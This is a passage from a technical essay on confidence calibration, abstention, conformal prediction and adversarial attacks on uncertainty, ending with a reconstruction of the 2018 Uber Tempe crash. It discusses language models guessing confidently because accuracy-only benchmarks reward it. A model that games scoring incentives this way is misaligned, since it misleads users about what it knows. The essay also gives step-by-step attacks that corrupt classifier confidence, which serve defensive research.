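With scores of 2 and 0, a temperature of 2 lowers the probability of an obstacle from 0.88 to 0.73. Engineers choose the *T* that gives the lowest loss on held-out data, which takes a fraction of a second. This cut the 110-layer network's ECE from 16.53% to 1.26%. The label with the highest score stays the same, so accuracy doesn't change. Most of the conflict between accuracy and calibration was thus a side effect of training, and removing it required only some held-out data and dividing the scores by *T*. A more flexible correction with thousands of adjustable numbers raised the ECE to 25.49% because it overfitted the small held-out set.

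Temperature scaling can change the vehicle's behaviour without changing the most likely label. If the scores are −5 for "obstacle" and 0 for "clear", the probability of an obstacle is 0.7%. A temperature of 2 raises it to 7.6%, which is above the 2% braking threshold, so the vehicle brakes even though "clear" is still the most likely label.

*Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) examined newer designs before and after temperature scaling, because a poorly chosen training time can make a network overconfident and hide differences between designs. Penso's doctoral thesis on medical images, *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2025), reports that temperature scaling is still widely used and that wrong labels disrupt calibration even more than they disrupt training. For example, if a two-label network is right 95% of the time but one in ten held-out labels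 is wrong, the network will seem to be right only 86% of the time, and temperature scaling will make it underconfident. A temperature fitted on summer footage may also be wrong for winter footage.

### The risk–coverage curve

The simplest rule for abstention is to answer only when confidence is above a threshold. Coverage is the share of cases that the system answers, and risk is the error rate among those. Here is an invented example of a well-calibrated detector with 1,000 readings:

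| Minimum confidence | Answered | Errors | Risk | Unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 97 | 9.7% | 0 |
| 70% | 900 | 57 | 6.3% | 100 |
| 90% | 700 | 17 | 2.4% | 300 |
| 99% | 400 | 2 | 0.5% | 600 |

Plotting risk against coverage at every threshold gives the risk–coverage curve. The best point on it depends on how bad an error is compared with an unanswered reading. If an error is ten times as bad, the four rows have total losses of 970, 670, 470 and 620 units, so the 90% threshold is best. As with the braking threshold, this ratio alone gives the same answer, because the expected loss from answering, 10 × (1 − *p*), is less than the loss of 1 from abstaining only when *p* is above 90%.

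The curve depends only on the order in which confidence ranks the cases. The program that always reports "clear, 90%" is perfectly calibrated, but it can only answer every case or none because all its cases are tied. An overconfident detector may still rank its cases well. With two labels, temperature scaling leaves the ranking unchanged, so it can't improve the curve. It makes the reported confidence match how often the detector is right, so engineers can set a threshold from the costs as above without first counting errors at each possible setting.

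A system that abstains also needs another way to handle the cases it leaves unanswered. Penso describes medical systems that send low-confidence images to a physician. With the 90% threshold in the table, the physician would get 300 images but never see the 17 errors the system made with high confidence, which is why overconfidence is so dangerous in such a system.

### Prediction sets with a guarantee

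A system can return a short list of possible answers instead of abstaining outright. Conformal prediction builds such lists, called prediction sets, so that they contain the true answer with a chosen probability. Cresswell describes the standard procedure, which works with any classifier.

1. Choose an acceptable error rate *α*, say 10%, and set aside *n* labelled cases that the network hasn't trained on, say 99.
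2. Give each case a score for how badly the network's output fits the true label. A common choice is one minus the probability that the network gave to that label.
3. Sort the scores and take the one in position (*n* + 1)(1 − *α*), rounded up. Here that is the 90th of the 99. Suppose it is 0.7.
4. For a new case, compute the score of every possible label and keep those that score no higher than 0.7. In this example these are the labels with a probability of at least 0.3.

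Suppose that, for one reading, a detector with four labels assigns 45% to "pedestrian", 35% to "cyclist", 15% to "vehicle" and 5% to "clear". The prediction set is "pedestrian or cyclist", which is enough to decide to brake even though it doesn't settle what is in the road.

The set is guaranteed to contain the true label with a probability of at least 1 − *α* if the new case and the held-out cases are exchangeable, which means that every order in which they could have arrived is equally likely. With 99 held-out cases, the score of the new case's true label is then equally likely to take any of the 100 positions in the combined ranking. It is among the lowest 90 with a probability of 90%, and whenever it is, the set includes the true label. The guarantee holds even if the network's probabilities are poorly calibrated or make no sense. A change in the weather or an attack breaks exchangeability.

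The 90% guarantee is an average over all cases. If cyclists make up one in twenty readings, a detector could cover them only 52% of the time and still reach 90% overall by covering everything else 92% of the time. The guarantee also does not apply separately to single-label sets, which are the ones the vehicle acts on. If a two-label detector returns both labels for half of its readings, those sets are always right, so the other half can be wrong 20% of the time without breaking the guarantee.

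A program that always listed every label would have perfect coverage, so researchers compare methods by the size of their sets at equal coverage. Higher guarantees also need more held-out data. With fewer than 99 cases, a 99% guarantee forces the procedure to include every label. Penso considers prediction sets well suited to medicine because a doctor makes the final decision and benefits from a shorter list of diagnoses.

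### Confidence in language models

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and computes a probability for each candidate token. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes these probabilities from confidence stated in words ("I am 80% sure") and from behaviour such as hedging or refusing. A model can be well calibrated on one of these and badly on another, so a claim that a model is calibrated means little unless it specifies which one was measured.

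The probability of a whole answer is the product of its token probabilities, so it shrinks as the answer gets longer. Ten tokens at 0.9 each give 0.35. To compare answers of different lengths, researchers often take the nth root of the product, where n is the number of tokens, which here gives 0.9. Neither number is the probability that the answer is true. For example, a model that names Paris every time may split its probability between "Paris" and "It is Paris", so each wording gets only about half.

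Training affects these probabilities too. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reprints charts of GPT-4's answers to multiple-choice questions. The model's probabilities were well calibrated after pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token of a large body of text. They were less well calibrated after reinforcement learning, in which a model is rewarded for good answers. Kalai and colleagues explain that the pretraining loss pushes a model towards calibration, because rescaling probabilities that are systematically too high or too low would lower the loss. Reinforcement learning may optimize for other goals.

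A model's stated confidence is often unreliable, particularly in small models. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models with 3 to 9 billion parameters gave near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they were right. How widely a model spread its probability over candidate tokens was a much better guide to its errors. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) offers a possible explanation. Models' internal activations contain well-calibrated information about whether an answer is right, but it lies along a direction almost perpendicular to the one that determines stated confidence. Adjusting the activations so that stated confidence matched this information substantially reduced the calibration error. Some of the error therefore comes from how models report their confidence, and can be reduced without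 giving them more knowledge.

That doesn't make token probabilities the better choice in general. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) notes that earlier comparisons disagree, and shows that which method does better can depend on how confidence is measured, even when the answers are identical. The two can also be combined. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) has a model begin a number with "0." and reads the probabilities of the ten possible next digits. If "9" gets 60% and "8" gets 40%, the confidence is 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.85 = 0.91, where 0.95 and 0.85 are the midpoints of the digits' ranges. Another method samples several answers and measures how much they agree, which takes more computing. Training the models for calibration cut the ECE of an agreement-based measure from 17.62% to 9.67% on familiar kinds of question,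 and from 30.53% to 18.19% on unfamiliar ones.

Larger models do better when asked to state their confidence as a percentage. In July 2026, ffrench-Constant and colleagues published results for 15 models on 200 private multiple-choice questions, some of them deliberately unknowable, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. Guessing at random among four options and always reporting 25% confidence gives a Brier score of 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview shared the best (lowest) score, 0.103, but five models did worse than the random-guessing baseline. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367, and nearly all its stated confidences were either near 25% or above 80%.

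A single human volunteer, with internet access and one minute per question, scored 0.105. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored nearly the same, but it got 82.7% of the questions right and the volunteer got 70.5%. Constant forecasts at those rates would have scored 0.143 and 0.208, respectively. The volunteer therefore improved on a constant forecast by much more than the model did, and had a better idea of which answers were wrong. One person and 200 questions are a small sample, and newer models have since replaced those tested.

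### Scoring that rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues argue that language models produce confident falsehoods, known as hallucinations, for reasons that begin in pretraining. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so if a person's birthday is missing from the training text, a model can't distinguish the true date from the 364 false ones. They prove that, under simplifying assumptions, a calibrated pretrained model invents birthdays at a rate at least roughly equal to the share of birthday facts that appear only once in its training text. "Calibrated" here means that the model spreads its probability over possible texts much as the training data does, not that it states accurate percentages. Calibration in this sense conflicts with avoiding errors. The limit doesn't apply to every system, since a program that looks up known answers and otherwise outputs "I don't know" never hallucinates.

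Later training could teach models to abstain, but the usual tests discourage it. Most give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average and abstaining earns none, so guessing always has the higher expected score. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine graded this way, while the tenth gave at most partial credit for expressing uncertainty.

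OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% incorrectly, and abstained on 1%. Its successor, gpt-5-thinking-mini, answered 22% correctly and 26% incorrectly, and abstained on 52%. The older model ranks higher on accuracy, although it made almost three times as many errors.

The proposed remedy is to subtract points for errors and to announce the penalty in the question. If a wrong answer costs *t* / (1 − *t*) points, a model with a probability *p* of being right can expect

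*p* − (1 − *p*) · *t* / (1 − *t*)

points from answering, which is positive exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. A penalty of 1 makes guessing worthwhile above 50% confidence, a penalty of 3 above 75% and a penalty of 9 above 90%.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues tested the idea in their follow-up, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*, 2026). They put 4,326 SimpleQA questions to four models, with and without a safeguard in which the model answered twice and abstained if it judged the two answers inconsistent. The error rates below follow from the published scores with and without a one-point penalty.

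| Model | Correct | Correct with safeguard | Wrong | Wrong with safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

The safeguard removed between a third and two thirds of the errors, but it also lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. With a penalty of one point, it raised every model's score. But announcing the penalty wasn't enough to make the models cautious. With announced penalties of 3 and 9 points and no safeguard, all four scored below zero, so they would have done better by never answering.

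Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that real users seldom state a confidence threshold, so a test that announces one is less like ordinary use. The experiment shows that accuracy scores create an incentive to guess, but not how much of the guessing in today's models comes from that incentive. Developers can also resist the incentive, as OpenAI did when it released gpt-5-thinking-mini despite its slightly lower accuracy on SimpleQA.

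## What happens to confidence when inputs shift or are attacked

Temperature scaling and conformal prediction both depend on held-out data, so they correct a system's confidence only for conditions like those in that data. An obstacle detector may encounter fog that the data didn't include, and an attacker looks for conditions in which the detector fails.

### Calibration on unfamiliar data

*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019), by Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, is the standard demonstration of the problem. They trained classifiers on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and measured ECE on test images with 16 kinds of damage, such as blur, at five strengths each. Besides plain softmax confidence and temperature scaling, they tried two methods that average several sets of probabilities. Dropout runs the network many times, each time with a random selection of its units switched off. An ensemble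 combines several networks, here ten, trained separately from different random starting points.

The table gives the median and 75th-percentile ECE over the 80 combinations of damage type and strength.

| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, worst quarter | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, worst quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain softmax | 12.7% | 28.8% | 10.2% | 16.4% |
| Temperature scaling | 4.9% | 18.0% | 7.2% | 12.9% |
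| Dropout | 3.4% | 17.4% | 4.3% | 10.9% |
| Ensemble | 3.7% | 11.0% | 3.2% | 5.3% |

Temperature scaling helped, but much less when inputs were heavily damaged. Suppose a temperature gives the detector an average confidence of 90% in clear weather, matching its accuracy. In fog, its confidence might fall to 80% and its accuracy to 60%. A different temperature would correct this, but engineers would need labelled foggy readings to find it. For predicting clicks on advertisements, temperature scaling gave a median ECE of 11.3% on shifted data, worse than the 9.7% without correction.

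Ensembles did best on images. Separately trained networks tend to give similar predictions on familiar inputs, where the training data determines the answer, but their predictions vary more on unfamiliar ones. If five networks give an obstacle a probability of 95% and five others give it 35%, the average is a moderate 65%. Extra size alone doesn't explain the benefit, because doubling the width of a single network brought no improvement under medium or heavy damage. Five networks provided most of the gain, but running even five would take all of the obstacle detector's available time.

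Ensembles were still unreliable on inputs from outside the known classes. In one test, classifiers trained on the DNA of ten classes of bacteria also received sequences from 60 other classes. The best method was right less than 65% of the time when its confidence was at least 90%.

These networks are small by today's standards, but recent language models have the same weakness. In the 2026 experiments with reasoning models described in the previous section, calibration error was much larger on unfamiliar kinds of question than on familiar ones, even after training for calibration.

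Agreement between models can also mislead if engineers check it only on the original input. Singh, Keane and Pakrashi (2026), in *Robust Ambiguity Detection (RAD) From Model- and Feature-Space Consistency*, give the example of a university with ten equally good admissions models, all of which accept an applicant called Mary. Five would reject an almost identical applicant whose grade average is 0.01 lower, so Mary's acceptance is less certain than it looks. Their method therefore also tests the models on slightly altered versions of each case and abstains where the answers vary most. It performed about as well as existing abstention methods, but the alterations were random, unlike those an attacker would make.

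### Attacks on confidence

An ordinary attack can make a model highly confident in a wrong answer. Projected gradient descent changes the input to increase the loss, which keeps rising as the probability of the correct label approaches zero, so the attack continues after the predicted label has changed. Suppose a vehicle brakes when the probability of an obstacle is at least 2%, and its detector gives a real obstacle scores of 2 for "obstacle" and 0 for "clear". Lowering the first score to −1 changes the most likely label, but the probability of an obstacle is still 27%, so the vehicle brakes. At −4 the probability is 1.8%, and the vehicle drives on. A low threshold forces the attacker to make a bigger change, but it doesn't protect against an attacker who can make that change.

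Galil and El-Yaniv (2021), in *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, showed that an attacker can ruin a classifier's confidence without changing any of its answers. For each image, their attack works as follows:

1. Compute the direction in which a small change to each pixel would raise the network's confidence in its current answer.
2. If the answer is wrong, move the pixels in that direction. If it is right, move them the opposite way.
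3. If the answer changes, halve the step and try again. If 15 attempts fail, leave the image alone.

The attack left the accuracy of ResNet-50, an ImageNet classifier, at 76%. But the error rate among the answers the classifier kept, averaged over all levels of coverage, rose from 7.0% to 43.7%. No pixel value changed by more than about 1.3 on the scale from 0 to 255, compared with the 8 that RobustBench allows. The attacker computed the changes using ten similar networks, so it needed only the labels from ResNet-50 itself.

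With full access to another network, EfficientNet-B0, the attack raised this average error rate to 55.3%. The highest possible rate for the same answers was 55.8%, which would require every wrong answer to receive more confidence than every right one. A user who kept only the most confident fifth of the answers would have received almost nothing but errors.

Monitoring accuracy would not reveal this attack, and methods designed for abstention did not stop it. SelectiveNet, a network with a separate output for deciding whether to answer, was wrong on 0.12% of the CIFAR-10 cases it accepted before the attack and 8% afterwards. An ensemble of five ResNet-50 networks was more resistant than a single one, but its average error rate still rose from 6.4% to 27.9%. Standard adversarial training gave no significant protection.

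The attack requires the correct answers, or good guesses at them, which makes it hard to use on a large scale. Some attackers don't need them, though. Galil and El-Yaniv describe one who wants to bankrupt a lender and raises the model's confidence in every prediction that favours granting a loan.

An attacker can also make a system useless by making it too cautious. Cresswell cites attacks that leave the true label in a prediction set but add many others. In the earlier abstention example, the system sent a physician 300 of 1,000 images. An attacker who lowered the confidence of every answer would make it send all 1,000, saving no work. In *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness with Conformal Prediction*, Bao, Dang and colleagues designed an attack to make prediction sets less informative, and used it in adversarial training to build better defences.

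Attackers can also alter the held-out data. *Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets* (2024) offers guarantees against this as well as against altered inputs. In the earlier example with 99 held-out cases, an attacker who gave ten of them absurd labels could push the threshold almost to its maximum, and nearly every set would then include nearly every label.

### How an attack breaks the conformal guarantee

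In the earlier conformal prediction example, a label's score was one minus its probability, and the threshold was 0.7. The 90% guarantee relied on the true label's score being equally likely to fall at any rank among the held-out scores.

An attacker changes the new case after the engineers have fixed the threshold. Suppose the detector gives the label "pedestrian" a probability of 45%, for a score of 0.55. The attack lowers the probability to 20%, which raises the score to 0.8. That is above the threshold of 0.7, so "pedestrian" drops out of the set. The argument for 90% coverage no longer applies, because the true label's score is now much more likely to be near the top of the ranking than anywhere else.

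In *Adversarially Robust Conformal Prediction*, Gendler, Weng and colleagues (2022) found that prediction sets meant to contain the true label 90% of the time did so for only 27% of attacked images on CIFAR-10, 29% on CIFAR-100 and 38% on ImageNet. On the two CIFAR datasets, they limited the attack to a Euclidean length of 0.125 (the square root of the sum of squared changes to colour values, which range from 0 to 1). Spread evenly over a CIFAR image, this changes each colour value by about 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 255.

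### Restoring the guarantee

If engineers knew the most that an attack could add to a score, they could raise the threshold by the same amount. For an ordinary neural network this maximum is generally unknown. Gendler and colleagues obtain one through randomised smoothing, which replaces the score with its average over many copies of the input, each with different random noise. Two similar inputs have largely overlapping clouds of noisy copies, so a small attack can't change the average much. To make the limit exact, they transform the average:

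*s*(*x*, *y*) = Φ⁻¹( average of *S*(*x* + noise, *y*) )

*S* is the original score for input *x* and label *y*. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, which converts a number between 0 and 1 into a number of standard deviations. If the noise has standard deviation *σ* and the attack has length *δ* or less, *s* can change by at most *δ*/*σ*. The new guarantee then takes three steps:

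1. By the usual argument, the true label's score on the clean input is at or below the threshold *τ* with a probability of at least 90%.
2. The attack adds at most *δ*/*σ* to that score.
3. The score on the attacked input is therefore at or below *τ* + *δ*/*σ* with a probability of at least 90%, and a set with this higher threshold contains the true label.

With *δ* = 0.125 and *σ* = 0.25, the threshold rises by 0.5. An average score of 0.7 becomes 0.52 after the transformation, and adding 0.5 gives 1.02, or an average score of 0.85. The minimum average probability for including a label therefore falls from 30% to about 15%. If the detector gives "pedestrian" 45%, "cyclist" 33%, "vehicle" 17% and "clear" 5%, its set grows from two labels to three.

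The sets are larger even without an attack, because the threshold is always higher. The network also has to handle the noise, and when it was not trained on noisy images, the sets contained nine of CIFAR-10's ten labels on average. Training on noisy images made the sets smaller but reduced the network's accuracy on clean images from 90% to 75%. Gendler and colleagues suggest using the larger sets only when a separate detector finds signs of an attack. But the proof mentioned earlier shows that detecting attacks is no easier than resisting them, so this probably just moves the difficulty to the detector.

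In *Provably Robust Conformal Prediction with Improved Efficiency*, Yan, Romano and Weng (2024) found that the guarantee is proved only for the exact average over all possible noise, whereas a real program averages a limited number of noisy copies, such as 256. The resulting sampling errors are hard to control because the threshold depends on every held-out image. If each of 10,000 averages has a 99.9% chance of being within its margin of error, there is less than a 0.005% chance that all of them are.

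Their repair treats the sampled average itself as the score and allows for sampling error only on the new image. With *N* noisy copies and a probability *β* of exceeding the margin, the margin is

√( ln(1/*β*) / (2*N*) )

For *N* = 256 and *β* = 0.001 this is 0.116, and the method adds it once before the allowance for the attack and once after. The threshold rises from 0.7 to 0.816, then to 0.919 with the allowance, and finally to 1.035. No score can exceed 1, so the set contains every label and the guarantee is useless in practice.

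The same thing happened in their experiments until they added further improvements. The table shows the average number of labels in sets with a 90% guarantee.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repaired guarantee alone | 10 of 10 | 100 of 100 | 1,000 of 1,000 |
| With rescaled scores | 2.3 of 10 | 26 of 100 | 59 of 1,000 |
| With rescaled scores and training for small sets | 2.3 of 10 | 18 of 100 | – |

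Rescaling leaves fewer scores close to the threshold, so raising the threshold admits fewer extra labels. The ImageNet figure also relies on a tighter estimate of the sampling error. Much of the original increase in set size was therefore a side effect of the method. Some of the rest comes from limited computing power, since using 4,096 noisy copies instead of 256 shrank the CIFAR-10 sets from 2.3 labels to 1.8 but took 16 times the computation.

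Later methods try to avoid this extra computation. *Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction* (2024) uses software that proves bounds on a network's outputs, so it needs no random noise and can handle attacks limited in other ways. *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* (2025) needs only one noisy copy of each input. Robust sets of this kind still assume that the attack stays within a set limit, which a large sticker on a trailer may exceed.

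### Adversarial training and the size of prediction sets

Cresswell reports a finding by Liu and colleagues (2024) that adversarial training makes networks less certain overall and enlarges prediction sets even on clean inputs. This happens even though the training makes the underlying scores more stable, which would seem to help keep prediction sets small under attack.

Lower confidence alone need not enlarge the sets, because calibrating the threshold on held-out data adjusts for it. The sets grow when the true label stands out less from the others. Lost accuracy has a similar effect. A network that is right 90% of the time can reach 90% coverage with one label per image, but one that is right 80% of the time must list more than one label for some images to reach the same coverage. If lost accuracy is the main cause, the extra training images that nearly closed the accuracy gap on CIFAR-10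 should also shrink the sets, but the finding doesn't settle this.

Gendler and colleagues provide a partial reply. In one CIFAR-10 experiment, their prediction sets became smaller when they replaced a network trained on random noise with one trained on attacks against smoothed classifiers. Both networks had already sacrificed some performance for robustness, so this doesn't contradict Liu and colleagues, who were concerned with the drawbacks of adversarial training itself. But it suggests that adversarial training is a good choice for engineers who have decided to accept the drawbacks of robust sets. The experiment favoured the defence, because the training used the same kind and size of attack as the test, yet coverage still fell slightly short of 90% when the threshold was not raised.

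### Adjusting the threshold after each error

Conditions can also change gradually, as when autumn turns to winter, and then a system can correct itself as it goes. Gibbs and Candès proposed a method for this in 2021, called adaptive conformal inference. After each decision it adjusts the error rate *α* that determines the threshold:

*α*ₜ₊₁ = *α*ₜ + *γ* · (*α* − errₜ)

Here *α* without a subscript is the target error rate, *α*ₜ is the rate the method uses for decision *t*, and errₜ is 1 if the set missed the true label and 0 if it did not. The number *γ* controls how fast the method reacts. With a target of 0.10, *γ* = 0.05 and the same 99 held-out scores as before, three decisions might go like this:

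| Decision | *α*ₜ | Threshold | True label in the set? | Next *α*ₜ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 90th score | No | 0.055 |
| 2 | 0.055 | 95th score | Yes | 0.060 |
| 3 | 0.060 | 94th score | No | 0.015 |

Each miss lowers *α*ₜ by 0.045 and makes the sets larger, while each success raises it by 0.005. Nine successes therefore offset one miss, which matches the target rate. A miss on a fourth decision would push *α*ₜ below zero, and the next set would contain every label.

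This also explains the guarantee. When *α*ₜ is below zero the set can't miss, and when it is above one the set is empty and must miss, so *α*ₜ stays between −0.05 and 1.05. The difference between the number of misses and the target number is the net change in *α*ₜ divided by *γ*, which in this example is at most 0.95 / 0.05 = 19. After 1,000 decisions, the miss rate is therefore within 1.9 percentage points of 10%. This holds even if the data aren't exchangeable or an attacker chooses every input.

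The method needs feedback soon after each decision on whether it was wrong. Feedback on whether an obstacle was real may reach a vehicle within seconds, but a lender may wait years to see whether a borrower repays. If feedback takes three seconds to arrive, the obstacle detector makes 30 more decisions before it can respond to a miss.

The guarantee also applies only to average coverage over time. A program that output every label nine times out of ten and an empty set the tenth time would have exactly 90% coverage but be useless. An attacker could wait and cause a miss only when it would lead to a crash, and the long-run average would hardly change.

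### Abstention as a pretext

The operator of a system can also manipulate the confidence it reports. Rabanser and colleagues (2025) trained models to report artificially low confidence for a chosen group of inputs while keeping predictions accurate. They point out that an institution could use this to refuse service to certain people. A bank, for example, could send one neighbourhood's loan applications into endless review and blame the model's uncertainty.

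An overall calibration measure such as expected calibration error (ECE) might not reveal this manipulation. Suppose the targeted group makes up 2% of applicants, and the model decides 95% of their cases correctly but reports 60% confidence. If the model is otherwise perfectly calibrated, the manipulation adds at most 0.7 percentage points to its ECE. A reliability diagram is more useful because it would show that decisions with a stated confidence of 60% are right more than 60% of the time.

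Rabanser and colleagues propose that an auditor check for such underconfidence on a reference dataset. A cryptographic proof would show that the reported confidence comes from the model the institution actually uses, without revealing the model. The dataset has to include enough people from the targeted group, and an institution that wanted to hide the practice would have reason to target a group the dataset leaves out.

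## Deciding in time: when to stop gathering evidence or computing

Instead of abstaining, a system that is unsure of its answer can wait for more evidence or compute for longer, which usually improves the answer but always delays it. In the obstacle detector example, the vehicle travels another two metres during each extra reading.

### How to measure timeliness

Latency varies from one decision to the next, so an average alone is of little use. The median is the time within which half the decisions arrive. Tail latency measures the slowest decisions, for example as the time within which 99% arrive. Where there is a deadline, engineers also count the share of decisions that miss it. A detector with a median of 40 milliseconds may still miss its 100-millisecond deadline on 2% of readings, or once every five seconds on average. Isolated misses do little harm, because the next reading follows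 a tenth of a second later. But crowded scenes can take longer to process, so the same 2% miss rate may include runs of ten misses, during which the vehicle travels 20 metres without a timely decision in the streets with the most pedestrians.

Under a deadline, all answers that arrive in time count equally, even though the scene keeps changing. Streaming accuracy, which *Towards Streaming Perception* (2020) introduced, accounts for these changes. The benchmark feeds timestamped camera frames to a running program, which keeps its latest estimate of the scene in a buffer. It repeatedly reads the buffer and compares the estimate with the true scene at that moment. If the program is still processing a newer frame, the old estimate is scored. Pylot's timely accuracy is based on the same idea.

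A detector that needs 250 milliseconds per frame cannot keep up when frames arrive every 100 milliseconds. Each time it finishes a frame, it starts on the newest one and skips those in between. Its latest estimate is always 0.25 to 0.55 seconds old, and a vehicle travelling at 20 metres per second moves 5 to 11 metres in that time. *Real-time Object Detection for Streaming Perception* (2022) reports that detectors slower than the frame interval lose much of their accuracy in this way. YOLOX, a fast detector, stayed within the interval even on larger images, so its loss did not grow with image size. *Towards Latency-Aware 3D Streaming Perception for Autonomous Driving* (2025) extends the test to 3D object detectors and lets engineers set the delays to match their own hardware.

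Extra hardware removes a budget conflict only if the work can run in parallel. *Chanakya* (2021), which presents a system that learns to adjust its perception settings while running, simulated an unlimited number of graphics processors. The system handled more frames per second, but each frame took as long as before. In the example above, extra processors would let the detector start on each frame as soon as it arrives, so its estimate would be at most 0.35 seconds old, but never less than 0.25.

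### Wald's sequential test

The statistician Abraham Wald developed the sequential probability ratio test in the 1940s to decide when to stop collecting evidence. The test compares two hypotheses after every observation and stops once the evidence favours one of them strongly enough.

Say that each of the detector's readings is right 70% of the time, independently of the others, and that an obstacle and a clear road are equally likely at the start. A reading of "obstacle" is 0.7/0.3, or 7/3, times as likely when there is an obstacle as when there is none, so it multiplies the odds of an obstacle by 7/3. A reading of "clear" divides them by 7/3. The odds therefore depend only on the lead *k*, the number of "obstacle" readings minus the number of "clear" ones:

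odds of an obstacle = (7/3)^*k*

Twelve readings for one label and eight for the other are as strong evidence as four against none. If the detector stops when either label leads by 4, the odds that it is right are (7/3)⁴, or 29.6 to 1, so its error rate is 1/30.6, or 3.3%.

The average number of readings follows from the speed at which the lead grows. Each reading moves the lead one step towards the truth with a probability of 0.7 and one step away with a probability of 0.3, which is 0.4 steps towards the truth on average. When the test stops, the lead is 4 in the right direction 96.7% of the time and 4 in the wrong direction 3.3% of the time, which averages 3.74. Getting there takes 3.74/0.4, or about 9.3 readings. For readings that are right with probability *p*,

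error rate = 1 / (1 + (*p* / (1 − *p*))^*k*)

average number of readings = *k* · (1 − 2 · error rate) / (2*p* − 1)

The table applies these formulas to a detector that always assumes 70%.

| Readings actually right | Lead required | Error rate | Reported confidence | Average readings | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 4 | 3.3% | 96.7% | 9.3 | 19 m |
| 70% | 9 | 0.05% | 99.95% | 22.5 | 45 m |
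| 60% | 4 | 16.5% | 96.7% | 13.4 | 27 m |
| 60% | 9 | 2.5% | 99.95% | 42.7 | 85 m |

When the 70% figure is correct, each extra step of lead cuts the error rate by more than half and uses up about five metres. A detector that took a fixed number of readings and went with the majority would need 19 for a 3.3% error rate, about twice the sequential test's average. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no other test with the same error rates needs fewer readings on average. Half the sequential test's decisions come within 8 readings, but about one in twenty takes more than 20, which is longer than the fixed rule.

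Requiring the same lead in both directions makes little sense if hitting something is 50 times as bad as braking for nothing. After a lead of 4 for "clear", the chance of an obstacle is still 3.3%, above the 2% at which braking is the better choice. The detector could instead brake at a lead of 2 for "obstacle" and drive on only at a lead of 5 for "clear". When there is an obstacle, it would decide after 4.8 readings on average instead of 9.3, and miss 1.2% of obstacles instead of 3.3%. But it would brake for nothing on 18% of clear roads.

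In the lower half of the table, fog has reduced the share of correct readings to 60%. With a lead of 4, the detector is wrong five times as often as before but still reports 96.7% confidence, because it still multiplies the odds by 7/3. Engineers can check one warning sign without knowing the right answers: decisions take 13.4 readings on average instead of 9.3. Mud on the lens gives no such warning. If a smudge distorts every reading in the same way, the first four readings agree, and the detector stops there with 96.7% confidence. Because the last three readings only repeat the first, they add no evidence, and the detector is wrong 30% of the time.

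### The Tempe crash, second by second

Uber's test vehicle took many readings of Elaine Herzberg before it killed her in 2018, but its software repeatedly discarded the information it had derived from them. The National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, used the vehicle's data to reconstruct the last seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

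| Seconds before impact | Label | What the software predicted or did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Predicted no path for her |
| 5.2 | Other | Predicted that she would stay still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Predicted that she would stay still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Predicted that she would travel along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternated between the two predictions |
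| 2.6 | Bicycle | Predicted that she would stay still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Predicted that she would travel along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Saw her partly in the vehicle's lane and planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Recognised an emergency and suppressed braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Ended the suppression, sounded an alert and planned to slow down gradually |

The software predicted an object's path partly from its earlier positions. Whenever the object's label changed, the software ignored those positions and started again, as if the sequential test had reset its accumulated evidence to zero. Yet the earlier positions were still evidence that something was moving into the vehicle's path, whether it was a cyclist or a car. The software never settled on the label "pedestrian", and the vehicle travelled almost 90 metres between when the software first detected the pedestrian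 and when it recognised the emergency.

By then the vehicle had about 22 metres left. Uber had limited automatic braking to 7 metres per second squared, and a vehicle going 43 miles per hour needs about 27 metres to stop at that rate. Tempe police calculated that the vehicle could brake at about 9 metres per second squared on that road, which would have stopped it in about 21 metres if the brakes had reached full force at once. The software suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. After that second the collision was still unavoidable within Uber's limits, and Uber had not designed the software to brake hard just to soften an impact. The vehicle was travelling at 39 miles per hour just before it hit her.

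The NTSB timeline shows that the alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact, at the end of the one-second suppression rather than during it as the earlier account of the crash stated. The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact and braked 0.7 seconds after it.

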